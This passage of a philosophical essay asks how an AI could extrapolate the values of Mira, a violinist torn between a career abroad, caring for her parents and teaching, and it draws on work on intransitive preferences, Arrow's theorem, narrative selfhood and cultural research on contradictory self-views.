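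Because Mira's preferences form a circle, an AI can determine which life she ends up with by choosing the order of its questions, even if she answers every one honestly. If it has her compare P with T and then compare the winner with F, she ends up with F. Starting with T and F leads to P, and starting with F and P leads to T.

### Do people choose in circles?

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory often can't describe people's preferences even approximately, because it requires them to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

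| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Seventeen of the 62 students preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and none had the opposite circle of preferences. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence. May didn't let the students say they were indifferent, which might have produced some of the circles, but carelessness alone would have produced circles in both directions.

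A person's preferences can also form a circle without any counting of criteria. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. The first of five gambles offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less with slightly better odds, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. A sizeable group of people chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when they compared the first with the last. They may have ignored differences in the odds that were too small to notice. Mira could end up in the same kind of circle if she accepted a series of slightly better contracts, each taking away a few more of her Sundays at home, and then found that she would rather have the job she started with.

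*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority voting among people with orderly rankings can produce any pattern of preferences. So an AI that saw Mira choose in a circle would learn little about the values behind her choices, and couldn't work backwards to a unique set of them.

It is also debatable whether a circle is a mistake. For May, preferring A to B means being more likely to choose A when offered just those two, and that definition doesn't require preferences to be transitive. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, argues that even rational preferences need not always be transitive, because someone's grounds for preferring A to B may differ from their grounds for preferring B to C. That is plausible for Mira's values but less so for money, where Nurmi makes an exception.

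### Arrow's conditions

Arrow published his theorem in 1951. He wanted to know whether any procedure could combine people's rankings of some alternatives, with ties allowed, into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet. The last column of the table translates them for Mira.

| Condition | For voters | For Mira's values |
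|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure handles every possible combination of rankings | It works however her values happen to rank the lives |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle | She gets an overall ranking of her lives |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group | If every value favours one life over another, so does the overall ranking |
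| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail | There is no value that always prevails |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If everyone ranks x against y as before, so does the group, whatever happens to the other rankings | The overall ranking of P against F doesn't change just because some value moves T up or down |

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives and a finite number of voters. Majority voting, for example, meets all of them except social ordering.

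Mira's rankings can show why the conditions clash. Under weak Pareto, her three values together settle any comparison on which they all agree. An argument much like the one below shows that some smaller group of these values must have this power too. Suppose artistry and care together have it.

1. Artistry and care both put T above F, so T is above F overall.
2. P is either above F overall or not.
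3. If it is, artistry has prevailed alone, because the other two values put F above P.
4. If it isn't, F is at least as high as P. Since T is above F, T must also be above P. Care has then prevailed alone, because the other two values put P above T.
5. Either way, one value has overruled the other two. Suppose artistry has done so on P and F. By independence, it does so whenever the three values rank P and F like this, wherever T comes.
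6. Now change the rankings, as unrestricted domain allows. Let artistry rank P, F, T, and let the other two values put F above both P and T. P is above F overall by step 5, and F is above T because all three values agree. So P is above T, however the other two values rank P against T.
7. Repeating this kind of argument for the remaining pairs makes artistry a dictator.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to individuals in a 1986 paper on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. They gave one decision-maker several points of view, each with its own ranking. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for combining points of view, economists can't simply assume that a many-sided person has one overall ranking.

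Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, argued that a person who judges by several standards has to combine them, as a group has to combine the values of its members. Weighing a gain in artistry against a loss in care is then as difficult as weighing one citizen's gain against another's loss. Kavka was questioning the common belief that theories of individual choice have far fewer problems than theories of collective choice, because a rational person's choices reveal a single scale of value and difficulties start only when we combine several people.

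The theorem itself is beyond dispute, so what matters is whether its conditions suit a single mind.

### One person has only one set of rankings

Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that unrestricted domain doesn't suit moral values. Voters can change their minds about the same candidates, but a value can rank the same alternatives in only one way. Artistry ranks P above F because of what those lives contain. A value that ranked F above P, with both lives unchanged, wouldn't be artistry. If Mira learned that the orchestra abroad only played waltzes for tourists, P would do worse by artistry, but she would then be judging a different life. The proof stops at step 6 if the rankings can't be changed.

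This seems right about Mira's own deliberation. But Arrow wanted unrestricted domain because people have to choose a procedure before they know the voters' preferences. An engineer who designs an extrapolation procedure is in the same position, because the engineer hasn't met Mira and the next user will have different values. Hurley could still reply that the procedure may treat each user differently, and that its results for Mira need not match its results for someone else.

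In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that need only one set of rankings. They replaced independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if every value orders two pairs of options the same way, the overall ranking must also order both pairs the same way.

Neutrality is hard to accept. Suppose artistry favours playing a concert and all Mira's other values favour cancelling it. In one case her mother is dying, and in another her mother wants help choosing curtains. Neutrality requires the same decision in both cases because the values line up in the same way, but Mira could sensibly cancel only in the first. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about redistributing chocolate. Neutrality also has no effect on Mira's three lives, because no two comparisons between them divide her values in the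 same way. The single-profile theorems need a longer and more varied list of options, though an AI that imagined thousands of lives for her would have such a list.

The procedure also needn't handle combinations of rankings that never arise. Place Mira's lives on a line from the most music to the least: P, T, F. A ranking is *single-peaked* if it has a favourite point on the line and options rank lower the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a circle if the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked on the same line. The middle voter's favourite wins. Artistry and care have single-peaked rankings, but completeness doesn't, because it ranks T, the middle life, last. If it ranked F, T, P instead, the majority would put T first, F second and P last. Voting among values therefore works better for people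 whose values don't rank compromises last.

Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, describes the same dispute in engineering. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued that engineers' criteria are usually single-peaked, since, for example, less weight and more power are better. Gaertner replies with four designs ranked by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each ranking makes sense, but three of the designs form a circle like Mira's.

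### A dominant value

Unlike a dictator, a value of Mira's that always prevails does not override other people. Some people live this way. A nun, for example, might let her vows settle every conflict and be entirely at peace with that. Gaertner reports that, in the debate about how scientists choose between theories, Marcel Weber thinks fruitfulness should dominate the other criteria, while Samir Okasha considers giving accuracy that role and decides against it.

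A "dictator" in Arrow's sense may not control the outcome. Aanund Hylland pointed out that if we look at only one set of rankings, the dictator could just be someone who is on the winning side every time. If Mira weighed all her values and ranked her lives P, T, F, the ranking by artistry would match hers exactly, even though care might have counted for a great deal in her decision.

Real dominance is more demanding, because the other values can only break ties. If artistry dominated, Mira would have to prefer Z, the life with slightly more music and no family, to P. She doesn't, so artistry doesn't dominate. An AI that made it dominate to get a ranking would be changing Mira's values instead of reporting them.

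### Looking beyond each pair

Another way out is to give up independence, as the *Borda count* does. It awards points for an option's position in each ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, each of Mira's lives gets six points. This avoids a circle, but the three-way tie doesn't help her much in choosing.

With a fourth life, Q, on the list, first place earns four points. If Q is the same teaching job as T with a longer commute, it comes just below T by every value, and T wins with 9 points to P's 8. But if Q is a slightly worse version of P, P wins with 9 points to T's 7. Every value still ranks P against T as before, and Mira would never choose Q, yet the winner depends on which Q is added. An AI could therefore settle her future by accident, just by how it drew up the list.

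One common reason for wanting independence is to discourage dishonest voting, which is less of a concern within a person. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people. Values can't vote dishonestly, although a person can exaggerate to herself how badly a life would turn out.

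Looking at other options can also help. If dozens of lives rank between P and F in artistry but none do in care, that is some evidence that P and F differ more in artistry than in care. But this evidence is only as reliable as the list of lives, as Q shows.

### Measuring strength

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 to include numbers for *how much* better one option is than another. He showed that these numbers don't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless they can also be compared between people. The invented scores below, which agree with Mira's three rankings, show why comparability matters for her.

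| | P | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistry | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Care | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Doing one thing completely | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | **18** | 16 | 17 |
| Total if care counts double | 18 | **26** | 24 |
| Total if completeness counts double | 26 | 16 | **27** |

Each life wins under one of the weightings. To choose between the lives, an AI would have to measure how far apart they are on each value and how much a point of one value is worth in points of another.

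It might manage the former by asking about gambles. If Mira, thinking only of artistry, found T exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of F, T would score 6.

The exchange rate is harder to measure. To say how much artistry she would give up for a certain amount of care, she would have to choose between whole lives, which she can't do. She may find smaller questions easier, such as whether to miss one concert for her father's birthday. But an AI that added up such answers would assume that the thirtieth birthday she misses matters no more than the first.

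Some criteria do share a common scale. In Okasha's example, a scientist multiplies the probability of a theory before seeing the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This avoids Arrow's result because probabilities carry more information than rankings. Jacob Stegenga objects that scientists can usually only rank theories by their virtues, and Mira can probably only rank her possible lives too.

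Grades require less information than numbers. Suppose T is "good" by artistry, "excellent" by care and "poor" by completeness, so its middle grade is "good". If the middle grades of P and F are both "acceptable", T wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing by middle grades meets all Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. But each grade has to mean the same thing under every value. If Mira judged artistry as harshly as her old teacher did, T might be "poor" by that value. Its middle grade would then be "poor", and it would come last. One person is more likely than a crowd to use such words consistently, but Mira may well have learned to judge her playing and her kindness by different standards.

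### Choosing without a ranking

Arrow's theorem rules out procedures that turn rankings of three or more options into an overall ranking while meeting all five conditions. It doesn't show that a person with several values can't choose reasonably. Mira can reject any life that is worse than another by every value, then choose from the rest without ranking them all.

Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, and the other conditions still hold, there must be a group of voters who each have a veto. The result strictly favours one option over another whenever the whole group does, and it never goes against any member's strict preference. If all three of Mira's values had vetoes, like the members of Wentworth's committee, P, T and F would all remain open. Gibbard's result usually counts against such procedures, because a society with many vetoes can hardly decide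 anything, but it seems to describe Mira's position fairly.

Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, but other difficulties remain. Nurmi imagines three advisers comparing two applicants for a professorship, A and B, on research, teaching and fundraising. Two advisers each prefer A on two of the three counts, though not the same two, and the third prefers B on all three. If each adviser gives an overall verdict, A wins by two to one. If they vote on each count separately, B wins on two of the three. Mira could get a similar split between P and F if an AI judged them decade by decade and then value by value. She would have to decide which method to trust, and neither is obviously better.

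Arbital approaches circular preferences by asking what would help. It suggests four ways to serve the person whose preferences among three pizza toppings go round in a circle:

- Give them the topping they would pick from all three at once.
- Give them the one they would enjoy most, going by measurements of their brain.
- Let them choose, and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what they would ask for once they understood that their preferences were circular. If that varied wildly with the explanation, use one of the other methods.

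It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with them, make error noises, serve your own favourite topping, or give pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best.

Offering Mira all three lives at once would stop the order of the questions from determining the result. Measuring enjoyment works better for choosing pizza than for choosing between ideals, because she might enjoy life at home most and still want to be a great artist. An AI could also check each life for hidden problems without ranking the three. It could read the orchestra's contract, find out how much nursing her parents will need, and warn her if the teaching job is about to disappear. It could also show her that her preferences form a circle, which might lead her to notice that she had judged one pair of lives hastily. But if a slightly different explanation would have led her to choose life abroad instead of at home,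 the AI would again be choosing her life for her.

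## Telling one's life as a way to settle inner conflict

A vote among Mira's values ignores how she came to have them. But if someone asked her why she was torn, she would probably talk about her first teacher, her parents, and the concerts and birthdays she had missed. Several philosophers think people become who they are by connecting such events into a story. If so, Mira might decide what to do next by asking how her story should continue.

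### A self made by its story

Marya Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) distinguishes two meanings of "Who am I?" Someone with amnesia is asking which person they are, which she calls the *reidentification question*. A confused adolescent already knows that, and is asking what they believe and value. Schechtman calls this the *characterisation question*, and it is the one troubling Mira.

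Schechtman's answer is *narrative self-constitution*. She describes the process as "organizing one's experience according to an implicit narrative" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of her book, *The Constitution of Selves*). This doesn't require writing the story down. If Mira takes a bad rehearsal as a setback on the way to a career, she is already giving it a place in a story.

Schechtman sets two requirements for a person's life story, as Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) explain in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*. The *reality constraint* rules out stories that rest on delusions or gross factual errors, or that the person won't revise when the evidence goes against them. The *articulation constraint* requires the person to be able to explain, at least locally, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. Schechtman gives the example of a man whose behaviour shows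 a hostility towards his brother that he has never noticed. She counts the hostility as part of his story, but as less his own than the parts he can explain.

Mackenzie and Poltera reply that the hostility may be central to who he is, even though he can't govern it because he is unaware of it. This seems right. Mira has spent years explaining her artistic ambition to teachers and juries, but has never had to explain why she listens for her father's cough. If an AI extrapolating her values gave more weight to whatever she could put into words, it would favour her ambition merely because she had more practice explaining it.

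### Acting so that the story continues

David Velleman thinks stories also guide action. In *The Self as Narrator* (2005), he discusses Gilbert, an imaginary robot of the kind Daniel Dennett invented, which keeps up a running commentary on what it does. Dennett concluded that a self is only the fictional hero of the commentary. Velleman objects that the commentary can change what the robot does. Ward's *Moving Stories* (2019) recounts how Gilbert announces that it will soon go to the supply closet for batteries. Later, one of its routines would send it to the closet and another would have it save energy, and its memory of the announcement is enough to make it go. Velleman considers a system a genuine agent if it shapes its actions to fit what it has already said about itself.

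Velleman first thought "telling one's life as a story" was just a friendlier description of keeping one's beliefs, desires and plans consistent. He later decided that emotion holds stories together instead. The beginning arouses an emotion, the middle complicates it and the end resolves it. This could explain why people finish doctorates they would do better to abandon. Giving up halfway brings no emotional resolution, in Velleman's words "not even the resolution of disappointment".

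Mira may likewise feel that her twenty years of practice should lead to a career, whether or not that career would now be good for her. Economists would call this the sunk-cost fallacy, but Velleman treats wanting an intelligible life as a legitimate practical interest. Even if he is right, an AI should distinguish Mira's wish to finish what she began from a belief that performing is the better life.

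### Fitting two ideals into one story

A life story can include both of Mira's ideals without ranking them. The simplest way is to give each its own chapter, with the stage until she is forty and home afterwards. This only works if going home can wait. Her parents may die before she is forty, and by then she may no longer want to go home.

A story can also make one ideal the main plot and the other a subplot. Mira performs abroad, and her letters home run through the book. The main plot gets most of her time, but this isn't quite a ranking, since the subplot can contain what matters most to her. She would still feel the loss of what she has less time for. Davenport, who defends wholeheartedness, allows for such feelings by distinguishing emotions from the will, so that a person may be settled in her will and still have profoundly mixed feelings about herself.

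The remaining possibility is for Mira to make the conflict itself the theme of her story. She then understands herself as someone who has always been leaving one thing she loves for another. In 2014, the philosopher Thomas Schramme argued that a person can be *wholeheartedly ambivalent* in roughly this way. She may care fully about two opposed things, and a narrative that connects her past with her future can integrate her ambivalence into a single self. In Schramme's view, the disintegration of the self seems to be what is bad for people, and ambivalence needn't lead to it.

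Mira's conflict differs from disintegration, which Elyn Saks, an American law professor with schizophrenia, describes in her memoir. Mackenzie and Poltera quote Saks's account of an early psychotic episode, in which "Random moments of time follow one another" and sights, sounds and thoughts no longer go together. By contrast, Mira knows what she wants and how she came to want it, and she can explain why having both is hard.

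Frankfurt could answer that Schramme has changed the subject, because a person's life may make sense over time even though their will is divided today. That is true, but if the harm comes from disintegration, Mira has less reason to fear the division. *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* adds that one important kind of forgiveness, including self-forgiveness, contains an ambivalence that accounts based on wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. Mira might forgive herself for missing a family funeral and still hold it against herself a little.

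None of this tells her where to live. A woman who is always leaving has to be somewhere on Monday.

### People who don't live in stories

Galen Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, denies that people need stories at all. (His father was the P. F. Strawson who wrote about people's pictures of ideal lives.) He separates two claims:

- The *descriptive thesis* holds that human beings typically experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories.
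- The *ethical thesis* holds that doing so is good, and essential to a well-lived life or to being fully a person.

One can accept either claim without the other. The narrator of Sartre's novel *Nausea* thinks that people always tell stories about themselves and that doing so is a kind of bad faith. Strawson says that most academics accept both claims, but he rejects both.

Strawson's argument relies on a difference in temperament. *Diachronic* people naturally think that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. *Episodic* people don't, although they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers the water rushing up at him as he fell out of a boat, but has no sense that this happened to the self now remembering it. To have a narrative outlook, a Diachronic person must also look for a pattern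 in her life and, on the fuller account he accepts, see that life as a story.

Strawson gives little evidence about how common Episodic people are, beyond his own case and a list of writers he thinks were like him. He also assumes, without showing it, that the basic difference is genetic. Still, one genuine exception is enough to refute a claim about everybody, though it is much weaker evidence against the claim that most people live better with a story.

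Defenders of narrative have several replies, which protect different claims. Schechtman's view that a story can be implicit protects the descriptive thesis, because Strawson might have a story without noticing it. But this may make the thesis trivial. Ward asks why anyone should suppose the story is there if he has failed to find it in almost twenty years of trying. He thinks Velleman's version is better, since a person's choices might follow the emotional pattern of a story even if she never thinks of her life as one. That could be true of Strawson, but someone would have to show it from his choices.

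Mackenzie and Poltera report that Schechtman answered Strawson in 2007 by distinguishing the story of a *person* from the story of a *self*. To have the first, you must recognise that you continue over time and that your past actions affect your present rights and responsibilities, but you needn't feel close to your earlier self. An Episodic man can keep a promise he made ten years ago while feeling that somebody else made it. This saves modest versions of both theses, because nearly everyone thinks of themselves as continuing in this sense, and a responsible life seems to require it.

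The story of a self has a stricter requirement. It includes only the past that you still feel connected to from the inside, so one person may have several such stories in succession. Here Schechtman gives up the stronger descriptive thesis. She still argues that the two kinds of story should usually coincide, because your present self inherits your old obligations whether or not it feels close to them, and because a life in which the stories coincide is likely to be less alienated. This leaves her with an ethical thesis about what usually goes well, which a few contented Episodic people wouldn't refute.

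Mackenzie and Poltera defend a stronger ethical thesis and use Saks to show what truly episodic experience is like. The comparison seems unfair to Strawson, who can tell you what he did last year and plan what to do next. The pair argue more convincingly that Schechtman's account of selves assumes the present self is unified. People can feel estranged from part of themselves at a single moment, as Mira does when the artist in her is ashamed of missing home. Mackenzie and Poltera therefore prefer a looser model, in which a self-narrative consists of overlapping and even deeply conflicted fragments, a standard Mira could meet today without resolving her conflict.

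Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson's thesis limits the narrative view but offers no valid alternative to it. For an AI, the limit matters more. If Mira were Episodic, she could still hold both ideals, but asking her how her story should continue would impose a way of thinking that isn't hers. Strawson believes this can be ruinous for some people.

### Three ways to continue Mira's life

Suppose that Mira does think of her life as a story, and that these are the facts so far:

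- Her father taught her her first tunes at the kitchen table.
- From the age of twelve, she learned from her teacher to play through tiredness.
- At nineteen, she missed her grandmother's funeral to play in a competition, and came second.
- At twenty-four, she gave up a tour to nurse her mother for three months, and practised every night in the garage.
- She now has four pupils and an offer from an orchestra abroad.

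**Abroad.** Mira signs the contract. She had learned from the nights in the garage that she would play even when she was worn out and nobody was listening. Missing the funeral was her first sacrifice for this life, and she means to make it worthwhile. After her first solo concert, she plays one of her father's tunes as an encore.

Mira turns the contract down and stays at home. Winning second prize had never made up for missing the funeral, and she doesn't want to miss anything like it again. She had learned from the nights in the garage that she could have music without an audience. On Sundays, she and her father play at the kitchen table.

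**Teaching near home.** Mira takes on more pupils. She had missed a funeral for her music and given up a tour for her mother, and had regretted both. She teaches as her father did, and sends children home when they are tired. Some evenings she gets out the competition piece and wonders whether she chose well.

The first continuation favours the artist, and the second favours the daughter. The third favours the neighbour and teacher, and keeps the conflict as its theme. Each uses the same facts and invents nothing about the past. Mira could use any of them to explain herself, and each brings earlier feelings to some kind of resolution, though an uneasy one in the third.

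So coherence makes an answer intelligible once Mira has chosen it, but doesn't determine which answer she should choose here. Camp's *Stories and Selves* helps explain why, by pointing out that an event's meaning in a story depends on what it contributes to the ending. The missed funeral is a sacrifice if Mira goes abroad and a mistake if she goes home. She can't use its meaning to choose between those endings, because its meaning depends on which one she chooses.

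Requiring a life story to be coherent does exclude some stories. If Mira sold her violin, stopped speaking to her parents and took up tax law, it would be hard to fit these choices into a coherent story. But a good writer could probably do it by describing a woman who escaped everyone's hopes for her, including her own.

*Change Within Stability*, a mixed-methods study of identity in established adulthood, found that people sometimes make their stories clearer by leaving out what is less central to who they are. An AI that chose the most coherent continuation of Mira's story might therefore choose the one that leaves out the most of who she is. It would then reject teaching near home because that leaves out the least.

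### Accuracy, other people and authorship

Requiring accuracy rules out stories that depend on something false. Suppose Mira's old diary shows that she gave up the tour because she was afraid of playing badly, and that nursing her mother was partly an excuse. "At home" would need rewriting, since its best evidence of her devotion is that she gave up the tour. "Abroad" would need rewriting too, because the fear doesn't fit a woman determined to perform no matter what. Both stories could still be told in a more modest form.

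Retelling can also make a story less accurate. Strawson cites research suggesting that each conscious recall alters a memory. He also describes John Dean's testimony about his conversations with President Nixon. The tapes later showed that Dean was right about people's basic positions but wrong about what they had said in particular conversations. Mira might likewise be right that she loved both music and home, but wrong about which one made her cry at nineteen. An AI with her old letters could correct such details, but the letters wouldn't show how much each love should count now.

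Other people can supply facts that Mira has forgotten or never knew. Her mother might recall begging her to go on the tour. Saks's friends and colleagues had the more serious task of recognising that her belief that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts was a symptom and not a confession. Mackenzie and Poltera argue that the content of the delusion has no place in Saks's true story, although the fact that she suffers from it does. The same distinction is useful for Mira. If she wrongly believes that her parents will never forgive her for leaving, the years she has lived with that belief are still part of her life.

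But Mira's teacher and her parents would probably tell different stories about what she should do next, and each has something to gain from how the story ends.

That leaves authorship, the requirement that the story be Mira's own. Mackenzie and Poltera describe a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is your own if you wouldn't disown it after reflecting on how you came to have it. This might exclude Mira's habit of ignoring tiredness, if she came to resent how her teacher instilled it, but it wouldn't exclude her love of playing or of her parents. She could sincerely write any of the three continuations, so requiring the story to be hers establishes that she should be the one to choose but doesn't determine which she should choose.

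Who tells the story also matters, because telling someone a story about their future can help make it come true. If an AI told Mira that her life had been leading to Vienna all along, she might repeat this to her friends and then, like Gilbert with its batteries, go partly because she had said she would. The forecast would then look accurate, but a forecast that she would stay at home would have looked just as accurate if the AI had told her that first. The AI could reduce this influence by showing her several continuations together and pointing out which facts each one plays down.

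## Cultural differences in accepting a contradictory self

Frankfurt, Bratman and Schechtman all worked in the United States, and each treats some kind of unity as part of a well-functioning life. Psychologists have found that people elsewhere, especially in East Asia, more readily describe themselves in contradictory terms. If wanting a unified self is partly a local custom, an AI that made everyone's values consistent would impose that custom on people who don't share it. Whether the research supports this worry depends on which kind of contradiction the psychologists studied.

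### Naive dialecticism

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett describe a set of everyday assumptions they call *naive dialecticism*: things keep changing, opposites can exist together, and nothing makes sense apart from its surroundings. They trace these assumptions to Chinese traditions such as Daoism and contrast them with Aristotle's law that no statement can be both true and false. They also distinguish naive dialecticism, which can leave a contradiction in place, from Marx's dialectic, in which a synthesis removes it.

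They first found that about 12 per cent of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained a contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", compared with fewer than 3 per cent in an American one. They also found that 32 Chinese graduate students liked contradictory Yiddish proverbs, which were unfamiliar to both groups, more than 34 American graduate students did. The same students then took part in the studies below.

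| Task | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why daughters reject their mothers' values, and what to do | 26% saw both sides and sought a compromise | 72% |
| Explain why tests and grades have spoiled the fun of learning, and what to do | 12% saw both sides and sought a compromise | About half |
| Choose between logical arguments and arguments from context (0 to 4, higher for context) | 1.56 on average | 2.22 on average |

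The difference in the last row is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large but leaves plenty of overlap between the groups.

In their final study, Peng and Nisbett showed 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing brief reports of research. In one pair, a survey found that people who live long eat some fish or chicken, and another study found that strict vegetarianism is much healthier. Americans who read both sides believed the more plausible reports more strongly than Americans who had read only one side. Chinese students who read both sides had more moderate views of each. Peng and Nisbett think both groups made mistakes. Evidence against a claim shouldn't have made the Americans more confident of it, and evidence for the more plausible claim shouldn't have made the Chinese students more confident of its rival.

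These studies concern factual claims and other people's quarrels, so they bear only indirectly on Mira. As Williams pointed out, two desires can conflict without either being mistaken, so an AI could obey Aristotle's law of non-contradiction and still leave her desires in conflict.

Preferring compromise also differs from being willing to leave a conflict open. Most of the Chinese students looked for a middle way between mother and daughter. If they looked for one in Mira's case, they might recommend teaching near home (T), which would settle where she lives, and be puzzled that she found it so unsatisfying.

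### Traits, roles and ideals

Psychologists usually measure how far people apply these assumptions to themselves with the Dialectical Self Scale. People rate how strongly they agree with statements about themselves. Typical statements, paraphrased, are that you often agree with both sides of an argument, readily change your mind, and behave differently depending on whom you are with. *Dialectical Thinking and Attitudes toward Action Inaction Beyond East Asia* (Zell, 2017) reports on the scale's use with 3,797 students in 19 nations or regions.

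The scale combines several things that can occur separately. *Internal consistency* means your overall view of yourself contains no contradictions, while *consistency across roles* means you see yourself the same way whether you are acting as a friend, a daughter or an employee. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* reviews research in which East Asians scored lower on both, and *The dialectical self* adds that their self-views change more over time. Each of these differs from having incompatible ideals.

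| Kind of inconsistency | What it would look like in Mira | How one could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory self-views | She calls herself both outgoing and shy | See whether she accepts opposite descriptions of herself |
| Variation across roles | She is blunt in rehearsals and gentle with her parents | Have her rate her traits in each role, and compare the ratings |
| Incompatible ideals | She wants to become both a great artist and a devoted daughter | Ask whom she wants to become, and whether one person could be both |

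Most of the cultural research concerns self-views and roles, so it offers only indirect evidence about conflicts between ideals like Mira's. She could call herself both outgoing and shy without wanting to become more of either, and she could describe herself consistently, as ambitious and loyal, and still be torn between her ideals.

Self-esteem questionnaires usually mix flattering and unflattering statements, and a person who agrees with both kinds shows ambivalence about herself. Spencer-Rodgers and three colleagues (2004) found that Mainland Chinese and Asian American participants showed more of this ambivalence than participants from Western backgrounds, and that their spontaneous self-descriptions were also more contradictory. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* summarises a later set of studies in which people in China and Japan brought contradictory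 facts about themselves to mind more readily than European Americans did.

In a 2002 study of roles, Eunkook Suh found that Koreans' views of themselves varied more across situations than North Americans' did. Consistency was also a weaker predictor of happiness among Koreans. In the United States, people thought better of others who were consistent, but in Korea they didn't.

In 2007, Tammy English and Serena Chen found a more complicated pattern. Asian Americans and European Americans were about equally consistent across situations, except when one of the situations involved their family. Within each situation, the two groups were equally stable over time. English and Chen concluded that Asian Americans adapt their view of themselves to particular relationships. In 2011, they reported that varying between relationships was associated with feeling less authentic among European Americans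 but not among Asian Americans, whereas instability within a single relationship was associated with worse outcomes in both groups.

This matters for an AI that learns from behaviour. If Mira is blunt at every rehearsal and gentle on every visit home, the AI can predict how she will act from where she is. If it averaged the two, it would wrongly predict moderate tact in both places. Her variation also isn't muddle in Yudkowsky's sense, because she isn't contradicting herself.

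### Beyond East and West

Most of these studies compare East Asians with North Americans. In *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) tested whether the world has two kinds of self, first with students in 16 nations and then with adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They needed seven dimensions to describe how people see themselves, one of which runs from being consistent to being variable. A group could be independent in some respects and interdependent in others, and its profile depended on its wealth and religious heritage as well as on how individualistic it was.

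Differences within countries also undermine the simple contrast. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, combined many earlier studies and found that European Americans were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), which combines 139 studies using the Dialectical Self Scale, with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, South Korea, Japan and China had the highest average scores, many English-speaking Western countries were near the middle, and Latin American countries such as Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia tended to score lower. Asian Americans and Asian Canadians scored higher than other groups in their countries.

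East Asia does differ from the United States on this measure, as the early studies suggested, but the United States isn't at the opposite end. If these averages are right, a demand for a consistent self would seem more natural in Colombia than in California. Spencer-Rodgers also emphasises that people within every culture differ widely, so an AI could infer very little from Mira's nationality alone about how she regards her own contradictions.

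### What the questionnaires might be measuring

Some of the difference between countries may come from how people answer questionnaires. Someone who expects both sides to hold some truth may avoid the ends of a scale, and someone who tends to agree with statements in general will accept both "I am satisfied with myself" and "I feel useless at times". Either habit would look like a contradictory self. Psychologists can balance positively and negatively worded statements, but they can't easily separate an answering habit from the outlook that may have produced it.

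Translation is a further difficulty because the statement "I change depending on who I am with" might suggest tact in one language and insincerity in another. People also judge themselves against those around them, so a Korean who thinks of herself as steady may be comparing herself with other Koreans.

Much of the evidence comes from students, as does all of it in Peng and Nisbett's studies. In four of their five studies, the Chinese participants were living in the United States. Peng and Nisbett think this made the differences look smaller than they are among people in general. That is plausible, but students who go abroad may be unusual in other ways.

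People's answers can also change quickly. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* cites an experiment in which Chinese students abroad wrote about their life there and then agreed with more dialectical statements than students who had thought about their home town, the reverse of what one might expect. *Do Experiences Studying Abroad Promote Dialectical Thinking?* says that dialectical thinking varies with the subject and the situation. Someone may therefore accept contradictions in her emotions but not in her career plans, or accept them more on a day when she has been thinking about Vienna. If an AI asked Mira only once, at the end of a long conversation about her childhood, it couldn't be sure that her answer would hold at other times.

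These problems make the size of the cultural differences uncertain. But they don't fully account for the differences, which also appear in spontaneous self-descriptions and in how people explain a family quarrel, neither of which relies on rating scales.

### Whose norm is coherence?

The cultural objection to making people's values coherent might go like this:

1. Cultures disagree about whether it is a fault to have a contradictory self.
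2. No standard independent of those cultures shows that it is a fault.
3. So an AI that removed contradictions as faults would be judging many people by a standard they don't hold.

Heine (2001), in *Self as Cultural Product*, doubted that a consistent self is as useful to East Asians as to North Americans. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama suggested in 1994 that where people define themselves by their relationships, consistency can even be a sign of rigidity or immaturity.

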